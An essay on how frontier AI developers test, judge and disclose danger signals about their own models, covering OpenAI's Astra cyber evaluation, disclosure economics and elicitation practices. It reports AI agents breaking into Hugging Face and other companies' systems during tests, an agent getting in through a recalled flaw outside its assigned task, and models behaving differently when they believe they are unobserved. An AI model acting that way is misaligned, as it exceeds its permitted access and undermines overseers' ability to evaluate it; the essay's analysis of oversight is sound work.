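# Frontier AI developers as producers and judges of danger signals about their own models

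## What a danger signal is and who judges it

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. The cutoff is a matter of convention. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count general-purpose models no more than a year behind the best. In late 2026 the best-known developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Executives of all five signed a voluntary safety document that President Trump unveiled in September 2026, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. The sixth signatory, NVIDIA, mainly makes chips. The one-year cutoff probably also includes several Chinese companies, such as DeepSeek.

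A danger signal is a finding from testing, monitoring or staff which suggests that a model could cause severe harm. The abilities that make a model useful can also make it dangerous, since a model that finds flaws in a company's software for its owner can find the same flaws for a thief. Definitions of severe harm differ, even within one company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's danger levels and planned responses, defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. A finding that suggested a model could cause a disaster with 200 deaths would be a danger signal under the second document but not the first.

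### Where the signals come from

Most danger signals that reach the public start as evaluations, which are tests in which people give a model a set of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, and others look for bad behaviour such as lying or exceeding instructions. One evaluation that OpenAI uses has 322 questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment. Specialists working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, wrote the questions. Each question comes with four to ten statements, and a model gets credit for the question only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Thirty-six virology experts averaged 22.1%, while GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 55.78%. Those figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A system card is the report that a developer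 publishes with a model, giving its test results and safety reasoning.

Monitoring models in training and in use can reveal things that nobody thought to test for. Much of it happens during internal deployment, when a company uses a model itself before or without releasing it publicly. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* described giving some of the company's staff a model built for long-running tasks. Their use revealed failures that existing pre-release evaluations had missed, so OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from those failures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* conceded that the stakes of internal use rise as models improve, after the company's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test that July.

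Staff are the remaining source. OpenAI lists "employee escalation" among the channels through which it may learn of a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, user complaints, regulators and the press. Employees can also go public, as the OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam did in an open statement quoted by NPR. He warned that models are becoming so aware of their situation that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate them in settings where the models believe they are unobserved. His warning was about the tests rather than any one model's score, so it is hard to see which test could have produced it. If he is right, reassuring scores from the most capable models are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

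### One result from test to publication

OpenAI's finding that Astra is dangerously good at breaking into computers is unusually well documented, so it is a good case to follow from start to finish.

OpenAI's own staff ran most of the tests. They began with public benchmarks such as ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning each of 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into a working attack. Astra scored 100%. OpenAI suspected that the score was inflated because some of these flaws may have been in the model's training data. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and got in through a different published flaw that it recalled. So the staff built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public too recently for the model to have learned them, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra did far better on these than its predecessor,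 GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws.

The company's security experts then had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. The experts could supervise for safety but not offer ideas. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, though the experts later found that this build lacked some of the usual protections. It needed 12 more hours to break into the official release. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

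An outside firm, Irregular, tested Astra on its own suite of real software and hardware. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor. But it solved none of the seven hardest problems, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, meaning one with all its defences in place.

Next someone has to record a score, and the developer's choice of scoring method can change the result. On another of the cyber tests, OpenAI judged the public grading method unsound and substituted its own, which it reported to the test's maintainers. A biology test in the same system card has 60 questions on laboratory know-how, and OpenAI treats a score of 80% as a warning. Astra declined to answer many of the questions, so it scored 63.33% if refusals counted as failures and 90.00% if they counted as successes. OpenAI made the cautious choice and counted them as successes,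 which put the model above the warning mark.

The developer then compares the results with a threshold. For Astra's cyber results, the relevant threshold was "Critical", the highest level in OpenAI's framework, which is defined in words rather than by a number. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The framework gives no number for "many" and leaves the decision to "holistic judgment" of all the evidence. OpenAI's experts had two successes against hardened targets in a laboratory, and Irregular had none against fully hardened ones. OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical, but a company under more pressure could have relied on Irregular's result and rated the model one level lower,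 at "High", without saying anything false.

The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across OpenAI, makes the recommendation. Staff send it a Capabilities Report with the test results. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for deeper tests, and it may consult outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the group also assesses whether the protections around it are good enough. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms.

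The chief executive or a designee also makes the decision, and may do so without the group. A board committee can review it, and the board can reverse it. On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and it announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, it declared in a single post that Astra had met the threshold and that its new safeguards were sufficient for release. It released Astra two days later. The 2025 framework requires OpenAI to halt further development after a Critical finding until it has specified protections that match the danger. OpenAI both specified these protections and judged them adequate. It was also rewriting the framework at the time, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite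 its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported.

The developer also controls the last stage, publication. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise results to protect intellectual property or safety, and in Astra's system card it withheld the names of the browser and the operating system. It has also revised the card since release. On 9 September it added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability, and removed a chart comparing models. On 22 September it corrected the scores for a health test it had misconfigured. These corrections are to OpenAI's credit, and it logged them publicly. Readers would have had little chance of spotting the faulty health scores themselves because, as NPR notes, system cards often give little detail on how a developer reached its results. Some outside evaluators publish their own reports in full.

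So outsiders took part in the testing. After that, nobody outside OpenAI had a vote.

### Producing, judging and stopping

Those stages involve three roles: producing the evidence, judging it, and holding the power to stop. Different parties can hold these roles. For a company's annual accounts, management produces the figures, an outside auditor with access to the books judges them, and investors, lenders and regulators have the power to act on a bad verdict.

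At OpenAI, different people inside the company fill the three roles. Testers produce danger signals, the advisory group judges them, and the chief executive decides whether to release the model, under the board's oversight. The weak point in this separation is that the chief executive also appoints the advisory group. Firms like Irregular and SecureBio only produce signals. The auditors whom Brundage and colleagues propose would judge them. They would see confidential material, check the company's safety claims and reach their own conclusions, but the company would keep the power to stop. The document that the companies signed with Trump includes a voluntary pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, but it gives no outsider a veto either.

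The arrangement is common across the industry. Business Standard reported in November 2026 that the companies building the models still do much of the safety testing themselves, even as some of them call for independent assessment.

### The case for letting developers judge

One good reason for developers to judge danger signals about their own models is that the evidence is technical and few people can read it well. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told NPR that there are a few dozen outside evaluation organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy and has worked on nuclear safety, added that people who know enough will probably have had professional contact with those they assess. A fully independent judge may therefore be less competent, at least for now.

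Developers also have better access to their models. Their staff can test unfinished versions, including variants that do not refuse dangerous requests, and can watch a model work over months. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor by simulating more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. It also tests whether models can speed up AI research by giving them 41 real bugs that took its own researchers hours or days to fix. Outsiders have nothing like this, but a company can grant them access. As Brundage and colleagues point out, firms already open sensitive records to financial auditors, potential buyers and specialists hired to attack their networks.

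I think speed matters more than either of these. OpenAI began a partial pause overnight after a few days of alarming test results. An outside judge who first had to learn the model and then persuade someone with authority could hardly have acted as fast. In-house testing also lets a developer find a weakness during training and fix it before release. These are strong reasons to let the developer judge first and act immediately, but much weaker reasons to go without a second judge before release, when a week's delay is more a financial loss than a safety risk.

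Another argument for leaving the judgment to developers is that some of the evidence has to stay secret. Astra's tests produced working attacks on software whose makers had not yet repaired it, and publishing those attacks would have given criminals a way to exploit it. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. Brundage and colleagues accept that many of the relevant details should stay confidential, but conclude that if the public cannot check the evidence, somebody trustworthy has to check it on the public's behalf. That seems right, because secrecy limits how many people can see the evidence but doesn't require the developer to be the only judge.

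However, Brundage and colleagues write that outsiders are right to doubt companies "checking their own homework", given how that has gone in other industries. They add that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication even of outside tests that rely on confidential information. Outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether a company has softened or withheld a bad result. The company also stands to earn more if it judges that its model is not dangerous.

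The Astra episode seems to count in the developers' favour. OpenAI found something alarming, interpreted it cautiously and told the public within a day. It deserves some credit for that, although claiming to have built the most dangerous hacking model yet is also a kind of advertisement. Reassuring findings are harder to assess. In the same system card, OpenAI judged that Astra falls short of its "High" level for speeding up AI research, partly because it scored 78.05% on those 41 in-house bugs, below the company's own threshold. That may well be correct, but outsiders cannot rerun the test. They also cannot count the alarming findings that companies never disclosed.

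A developer's decision about its own alarming finding is reliable if it follows from the finding and would have been the same had acting on the finding been far more burdensome. A decision can turn out right without meeting these conditions.

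## Why a company might not look, tell or act

Acting on an alarming finding usually means delaying a model, which is expensive. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing an unnamed source, that Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year, or about $1.25 billion a week. Delaying one model for a week would lose only part of that, because customers would keep paying for older models, but falling months behind a rival could cost far more. Investors have even more at stake. In September, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March. If news of a long delay took 1% off that valuation, shareholders would lose about $14 billion on paper.

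A developer can avoid these losses without lying, by not running the test, keeping the result to itself or releasing the model anyway. Economists have studied all three choices for decades, mostly for ordinary consumer products.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a finished model, and releasing it carries a 2% chance of causing $100 billion of harm. The expected harm (probability times size) is $2 billion. Holding the model back until the company has fixed the problem would remove the risk but cost $1 billion in lost business. Someone who counted everybody's losses would hold it back.

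But the company doesn't bear all the losses. Suppose it would pay for only 10% of the harm, through lawsuits and lost customers. That share is low but plausible, since victims may be unable to prove which model an attacker used, and a company can't pay out more than it owns. Its share of the expected harm is then $0.2 billion. Waiting would cost it $1 billion, so it releases the model.

So far the company has only a rough idea of the risk. Suppose a test would confirm the 2% figure, and courts and the public are harsher on a company that knew of the danger, so its share of the harm rises to 40%. A higher share is realistic. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) points out that lawsuits over drugs, medical devices, cars and tobacco have all raised the question of what a company failed to disclose. With a 40% share, the company's expected bill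 would rise from $0.2 billion to $0.8 billion. That is still less than the cost of waiting, so the company would release anyway. The test would make nobody safer, and even if it were free, the company would be $0.6 billion better off without it.

Suppose instead that the law makes the company pay for 60% of the harm whether or not it tested. Its expected share is $1.2 billion, which is more than the cost of waiting, so it holds the model back. Testing is now worthwhile too, because it might show that the company doesn't need to wait. Suppose the 2% risk is an average across models like this one, half of which are harmless and half of which carry a 4% risk. Without a test, the company delays either kind, at a cost of $1 billion. With a test, it delays only if the model turns out to be dangerous, so its expected cost falls to $500 million, and any test that costs less than the $500 million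 saved is worth running.

The same test would still not be worth running for the company under the rule that punishes knowledge. If the company didn't test, it would expect to pay $0.2 billion. If it did, it would find a dangerous model half the time and choose the $1 billion delay over a $1.6 billion bill for releasing it, so it would expect to lose $0.5 billion. Society would gain a lot from the test, which would remove $2 billion of expected harm.

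Punishing companies that knew about a danger more harshly than companies that never looked for it can make the public less safe. There are decent moral reasons for the difference, but a company can anticipate it and choose not to look.

### When a rival would release anyway

The calculation changes if a rival has an 80% chance of releasing a similar model whatever the developer does, and an attacker needs only one such model. Holding back then prevents the harm only in the 20% of cases where the rival does not release one. The developer would pay $1 billion to avert $0.4 billion of expected harm, so even an executive who cared about strangers as much as shareholders would release the model.

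This is the familiar argument that somebody else will do it if we don't, and the arithmetic is correct if the 80% is right. But the company makes that estimate itself and has an obvious reason to guess high. The argument also leaves out that the company's release may make the rival hurry to catch up.

Competition weakens liability less than it weakens conscience. The company pays for the harm its own model does, whatever the rival does, so with a 60% share it still owes $1.2 billion. But if customers leave for the rival during the delay and don't come back, waiting might cost $1.5 billion instead of $1 billion, and the company would release despite its liability.

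The rival makes the same calculation. If each company expects the other to wait, waiting costs each of them $1 billion and both wait. If each expects the other to release, waiting costs $1.5 billion and both release. The two cases differ only in what the companies expect, since the danger and the law are the same. A believable promise to wait is therefore valuable, and a company that withdraws one weakens its rivals' reasons for keeping theirs.

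Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, according to reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index cited in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*. For the index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns about catastrophic AI risk, had seven outside reviewers grade nine companies. The panel included prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI, so the grades should be discounted somewhat. The commitments matter more than the grades, because the companies published them and anyone can compare the old wording with the new. Going by the example, companies would retreat like this once they stopped expecting each other to wait, though that doesn't prove this was the reason.

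### Why silence ought to look bad

Suppose a developer tests its model and finds something alarming. According to a well-known argument, the developer will tell people even if no law requires it to.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagined a seller with boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the number. The seller may be vague but can't lie. If he says nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If he says there are at least six, there must be exactly six, because with seven he would have said seven. Buyers always assume the worst that fits his words, so he may as well tell them the true number. This doesn't depend on competition, since even a monopolist with a poor product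 ends up admitting it.

Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal any of several facts about a product but cannot misstate them. The buyer treats whatever the salesman withholds as unfavourable, so the salesman does best by disclosing everything. Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes the rest are no better than the worst of those. Most readers of a long system card can probably take in only a few of its facts.

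The argument is strong where everyone knows that a test exists and that developers normally run it. If a company published its score on the same virology test for three models in a row but left it out for the fourth, readers would be right to suspect a bad score.

### Why companies get away with it

Grossman's argument fails unless buyers know that the seller has counted his apples. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't reduce their company's future earnings. Asseyer and Weksler (2024), in *Certification Design with Common Values*, summarise his result as showing that if some sellers don't know their own quality, sellers with bad news keep quiet and hide among them.

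The apple example shows how much this helps a bad seller. Suppose that half of the sellers have never counted, that every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and that buyers pay for the number of apples they expect. A silent seller may just not have counted, in which case his box holds 50 apples on average. Buyers end up expecting about 41 apples in a silent seller's box, so sellers who have counted fewer keep quiet and those who have counted more speak up. The silent sellers' boxes, both the uncounted ones and the poor ones being hidden, then do hold about 41 apples on average. If nine sellers in ten have counted, the figure drops to about 24, because buyers are surer that a silent seller has counted and is hiding a low number.

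Outsiders often don't know whether an AI company has looked for signs of danger in its own models. *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* (Freedman and Hadfield, 2026) describes how Anthropic reviewed its records after OpenAI announced that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic discovered that a contractor's mistake had given one of its test environments internet access, and that its models had hacked three other companies as a result, months before anyone noticed. During those months the company was silent because it didn't know, but outsiders couldn't have distinguished its silence from that of a company with nothing to report or one covering up the hacks.

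Freedman and Hadfield, who want Congress to license independent verifiers, say that the public learned of these incidents only because the companies chose to tell. That seems right about Anthropic but less clearly right about OpenAI, because Hugging Face's security team had noticed suspicious activity and could have gone public itself. Companies have less freedom to keep quiet when a victim knows what happened, and a worrying score on an internal test has no victim.

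Even when outsiders know that a company has looked, they may not draw the right conclusion from its silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, had people play a game in which one player held private information and chose whether to reveal it to the other. Senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders were right on average about how receivers would react. People judging AI companies rarely get that kind of feedback, because they seldom find out what a company left out.

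The review *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the argument that buyers will take a seller's silence as a sign of poor quality. One is that competing sellers don't interact strategically. When they do, two competitors may both keep quiet about quality even if disclosure is free, because telling customers more can start a price war. Another is that buyers already know how good or bad the products on the market are in general. Even makers of less harmful cigarettes had reason to keep quiet about long-term harm, because the news would have put people off smoking altogether. Unlike the cigarette makers, AI developers talk constantly about the dangers of AI, but they say much less about how often their own tests fail to detect a danger.

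Paying an outsider to test the product doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Asseyer and Weksler's model, buyers can't see which sellers have paid for a test, and a certifier that wants to maximise profit sets its fee so that only some sellers buy one. Those who do can hide a bad result and pass as sellers who were never tested, and they will pay more for a test because they have that option. An AI developer that hired an evaluator privately and published only good results would be using the same option.

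### How forced disclosure can discourage testing

A law that makes companies publish what they find could discourage them from testing. In the model in *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985), a seller fails to test and disclose only if disclosure is mandatory. Without the law, buyers suspect that a silent seller is hiding a bad result, so it may as well test and publish. With the law, buyers infer that a silent seller never tested, since it would have had to publish any result, and they have no reason to hold its silence against it.

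If no law requires disclosure and half of the sellers have counted their apples, a seller who hasn't counted gets the price of 41 apples. A seller who has counted can announce a high number or hide a low one, and gets the price of about 59 on average, so counting is worth about 18 apples to him. Under a disclosure law, an uncounted box sells as an average box, for the price of 50 apples. A counted box sells for the price of what's in it, which also averages 50, so counting is worth nothing.

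Polinsky and Shavell studied a more realistic version, in which companies can adjust their prices to what they learn. Testing then still has some value under a disclosure law, but always less than it would without one. The two couldn't find a simple rule for when such a law does more good than harm. When disclosure is voluntary, companies test more and the public hears more good news, but companies keep the bad news hidden.

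That trade looks worse for catastrophic risks than for products like toasters, because the bad news matters most. However, AI developers, unlike the companies in their model, can repair a product after a bad result. A dangerous finding that a developer keeps secret still does some good if the developer fixes the AI model. This is the best argument for leaving disclosure voluntary, although it depends on developers fixing problems that nobody else knows about.

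The problem with forced disclosure depends on the liability rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product does, however careful it was. Polinsky and Shavell show that mandatory and voluntary disclosure then have the same effect. Customers know they will be compensated, so they don't care about the risk, and the company has no reason to hide bad news from them. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it fell short of a legal standard of care. Companies meet the standard and pay nothing, so the problem remains. The strict liability result assumes that victims always get paid, which is doubtful for harm on the scale of $100 billion.

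A government could also require the tests themselves. Polinsky and Shavell accept that forced disclosure would do no damage if regulators could perfectly control how much companies find out, but they note that real rules fall far short of this. American rules require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not a heavier one, and mattress makers to test fire resistance for 30 minutes but not whether the smoke is toxic. Required AI tests would probably have similar gaps, because OpenAI discovered some of its long-running model's failures only when staff started using it, and no regulator could have listed those in advance.

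Choosing not to know is harder for AI developers than for the companies in these economic models, at least for some dangers. A test of how well a model breaks into computers also measures how well it finds bugs, which the company wants to advertise. The company has much less commercial reason to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological virus, or whether it behaves differently when its input suggests that nobody is watching. Even a developer that can't lie, like the seller in Grossman's model, can run a test half-heartedly and publish the low score.

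### Lower penalties for companies that report themselves

A government can also leave the decision to report with the company and reduce the penalty for companies that report. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, analysed a system in which the authorities investigate some people and impose a full penalty on those they catch. Anyone who reports their own harmful act pays a smaller penalty for certain and is not investigated. People report themselves only if the smaller penalty is no more than the full penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

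A hypothetical company with a 10% chance of getting caught and a full penalty of $500 million will report itself if doing so costs $50 million or less. At exactly $50 million, a company considering the harmful act expects to pay the same whether or not it plans to report, so the discount doesn't make the act more tempting. The authorities save money because they don't have to investigate companies that have confessed.

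The formula also shows why this would be difficult for AI. The chance that an outsider discovers a test result that exists only in the company's own files may be closer to 1% than 10%. The company would report only if reporting cost it $5 million or less, a small penalty for a company with billions in revenue. To get reports without giving up deterrence, the authorities would have to raise the chance of discovery, for example through inspections or protection for whistleblowers, or raise the full penalty, which Kaplow and Shavell cap at what the offender can afford.

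Their scheme also assumes that people know what they have done, and that an investigation will catch an offender who has kept quiet. That is plausible for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face, but a company has nothing to report about a danger that nobody has tested for. If the law excuses companies that didn't know about a danger, a lower penalty for those that report gives them no reason to look for one. American law on hazardous chemicals penalises failing to report a release separately from the release itself. This gives companies a reason to report, but it works only if someone has noticed the release.

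### What pushes the other way

Developers do sometimes hold back, as OpenAI did when it paused some of its work on Astra. The worked example leaves out several reasons they might.

Staff are probably the most important check on a company. They know which tests it ran and which it avoided, and they can resign or talk to the press. The OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam talked to the press about the tests themselves. Concealment is less attractive to a company that expects its employees to talk. Skilled researchers are also hard to replace, so the risk of losing them discourages a reckless release. But employees who own shares lose money from a delay, like other shareholders.

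Reputation matters too, though there is little evidence of how much. Five of the nine companies completed the Future of Life Institute's survey for its 2026 index. The institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that there had been little or no interest at first and that the index was "already having an impact in internal discussions", but he is not a neutral source. The highest grade was a C+, for Anthropic. The same index recorded the four companies' retreat from their pause commitments, so bad publicity didn't prevent that. Bad publicity can also fall on the wrong company, because a developer that admits to an incident gets worse headlines than one that never noticed its own.

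Customers push developers hardest to fix faults that harm the customers. A business that lets a model run its software will leave if the model ignores instructions or destroys files, so the developer has every reason to find and fix those faults. But customers lose nothing directly if a model helps a stranger attack a hospital. The apple seller in Grossman's example has to be honest because his buyers want the apples for themselves and pay less for a bad box. Few customers will pay less for an AI model because it is dangerous to other people, and some may take the danger as a sign of how capable it is.

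Investors gain more power over disclosure once a developer lists its shares on a stock exchange, as Meta and Google's parent company have, because shareholders can sue a listed company that hid bad news. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models how the threat of such lawsuits changes what companies disclose. The threat crowds out announcements of good news, and stricter law may be an efficient way to get information to the market. But investors care about danger only as far as it affects the value of their shares. In the worked example, the developer bears 10% of the harm, so its shareholders could complain about a hidden risk worth $0.2 billion to them. The other $1.8 billion falls on people who may own no shares and have no such right to hear about it.

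## How developers test their own models

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as help with a biological weapon. The developer picks a scenario that worries it and finds a harmless task that resembles the dangerous task in that scenario. Its staff try to get the model to perform as well as it can, score the result and compare it with how well people do. Then somebody decides whether the model is safe enough. Even an honest tester's choices at each stage can make the model look more or less dangerous.

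### From a scenario to a verdict

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 defines two scenarios for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches "CB-1" if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches "CB-2" if it could stand in for the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic placed Mythos 5.1 at CB-1 but not CB-2, so it judged the model dangerous under one scenario and acceptable under the other. A developer can also leave out a scenario, which can only make the model look safer. Meta omitted tests of manipulation and xAI offered no data on AI research, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

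Testers can't have a model help build a real weapon to see whether the weapon works, so they use substitute tasks. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 on designing RNA sequences and on predicting how changes to the shell of AAV, a harmless virus used in gene therapy, affect the shell's assembly. A model looks safer than it is if the substitute is harder than the dangerous task, and more dangerous if the substitute is easier. Nobody can be sure how the two compare in difficulty without doing the dangerous task.

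Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's full ability during a test. Testers who put little effort into it get low scores, and developers want low scores. In June 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, a critic of the companies, collected examples in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. On part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model scored 0.24, so the gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for its two models. Anthropic noted that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's, but Stein-Perlman faulted it for not explaining why.

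When other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that Meta's model wasn't dangerous, but Meta had reached that conclusion from a test that could not support it. Testers may also run out of time. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that developers sometimes test under heavy time pressure before a release.

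A model's score depends on how many attempts it gets at each task. In its only test of AI research ability, Google DeepMind originally gave its model one attempt at each task and reported a score of about 0.15. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. A model with a 10% chance of success on each independent attempt has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten. Counting several attempts makes sense for hacking, because an attacker can see when an attack has worked and discard the failures. It makes less sense for growing a virus, where a failed attempt may take weeks and a novice may not know what went wrong.

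Comparisons with humans depend on which humans take part and what they are allowed to use. The most informative comparison is an uplift trial, in which one group attempts a task with the model's help and a similar group attempts it without. Anthropic ran such trials for Claude Opus 4, according to a summary of the model's *System card* (2025). The reviewers for the 2026 AI Safety Index found that no company had run one for the flagship model they assessed.

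For Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, Anthropic had teams work with the model for 16 hours on a scenario involving either bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, or rare earths. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the results. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the rare earths scenario. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5.

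These opinions about what would have happened can be far off. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but the company's measured progress had only about doubled. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

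Anthropic concluded from the biology exercise and other tests that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. Graders never gave a submission more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model cited irrelevant literature and overestimated how new its ideas were. Mowshowitz, who is very worried about advanced AI, agrees with the decision. But he asks what higher score would have changed it, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have given one.

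### An estimate of 1.88 and a threshold of 2

Anthropic also worries that AI could speed up AI development, bringing new dangers faster than people can prepare for them. One numerical threshold in its safety policy is AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve.

Anthropic measures the pace by combining many benchmark results into one index and comparing how fast its models' scores have risen since October 2025 with how fast they rose before. According to Mowshowitz, it estimated a ratio of 1.88 in the Mythos 5.2 system card, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. When it fitted the trend 100 times, 32 fits gave a ratio of 2 or more. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

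The figures suggest that Anthropic has probably not crossed the threshold, but Mowshowitz argues that a company that can't rule out a ratio above 2 should treat it as crossed. The threshold covers only acceleration caused by AI, though, and other factors may have contributed. METR, which spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, put AI's share of the acceleration at about 80%, with a lot of uncertainty. If that share applies to the overall ratio of 1.88, AI alone accounts for a ratio of about 1.7. The overall ratio would have to be 2.25 for AI's part to reach 2, and that is near the top of Anthropic's interval.

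The estimate also depends on the period used for comparison. METR warned that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make recent progress look faster than it is. If the normal pace were 10% higher than the one Anthropic used, the ratio would fall from 1.88 to 1.71. Counting unreleased models can raise the estimate. Anthropic had reported a ratio of 1.7 in its card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, but METR estimated 1.9 because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released, according to Infobae. A developer that uses its best models internally for months can get a lower number by counting only the public ones.

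On 10 November, the day after the card's date, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its stock-market listing to state that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models, since the policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration. Zinner points out that both documents can be true, because the card is about one model and the prospectus is about where research is going. But a threshold meant as an early warning is more useful if the company considers where research is going before it assesses a single model.

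METR, an outside reviewer, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold, which would mean the warning was due even earlier. Outsiders can't tell from METR's published work whether they had. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

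### Did the reports get better?

Stein-Perlman's main complaint in 2025 was that companies reported strong results and then declared their models safe without explaining why. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. Its o3 model scored near the maximum on one of four biology tests and matched or beat experts on the other three, but OpenAI didn't explain why it still considered the model safe. Google DeepMind reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without comparing them to human scores. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which it had treated as possibly dangerous, but a weaker model can still be dangerous.

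The hacking tests had similar problems. OpenAI argued that its models didn't do well enough on professional-level challenges to be dangerous, but its Deep Research model had solved 70% of them, and OpenAI didn't state what score it would have considered dangerous. Google DeepMind's models scored low enough to suggest they were safe, although the company didn't give its thresholds either.

The best reply came from a reader who defended Anthropic's very high bars. He argued that the tests don't require a model to keep track of a long project or learn as it goes, so a model can do well on them and still be little help in the real world. This is a decent reason to set a high bar, and it makes poor elicitation matter less. But as the reader noticed, it applies to every model, so it doesn't explain why Anthropic judged one of two similar models potentially dangerous and the other not. Stein-Perlman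 doubted that the results affected companies' decisions much.

System cards in 2026 are better in some ways. Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.2 gives a confidence interval where earlier reports might have given only a verdict. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 explains the CB-2 decision by noting that the model still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. OpenAI includes results from outside testers that conflict with its own. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows a slight decline from the previous model on OpenAI's high-level biology tests, while the firm Sequitur Research found large improvements.

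The central complaint is still mostly valid. Mowshowitz describes Anthropic's procedure as gathering a lot of data and then going by "vibes", although he thinks the decisions are usually good. Developers rarely announce in advance which result would change their minds. Anthropic's doubling threshold is an exception, and because it is a number, outsiders could dispute the verdict within days. They can't do the same for CB-2, which has no numerical threshold.

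### The AI Safety Index's grades for risk assessment

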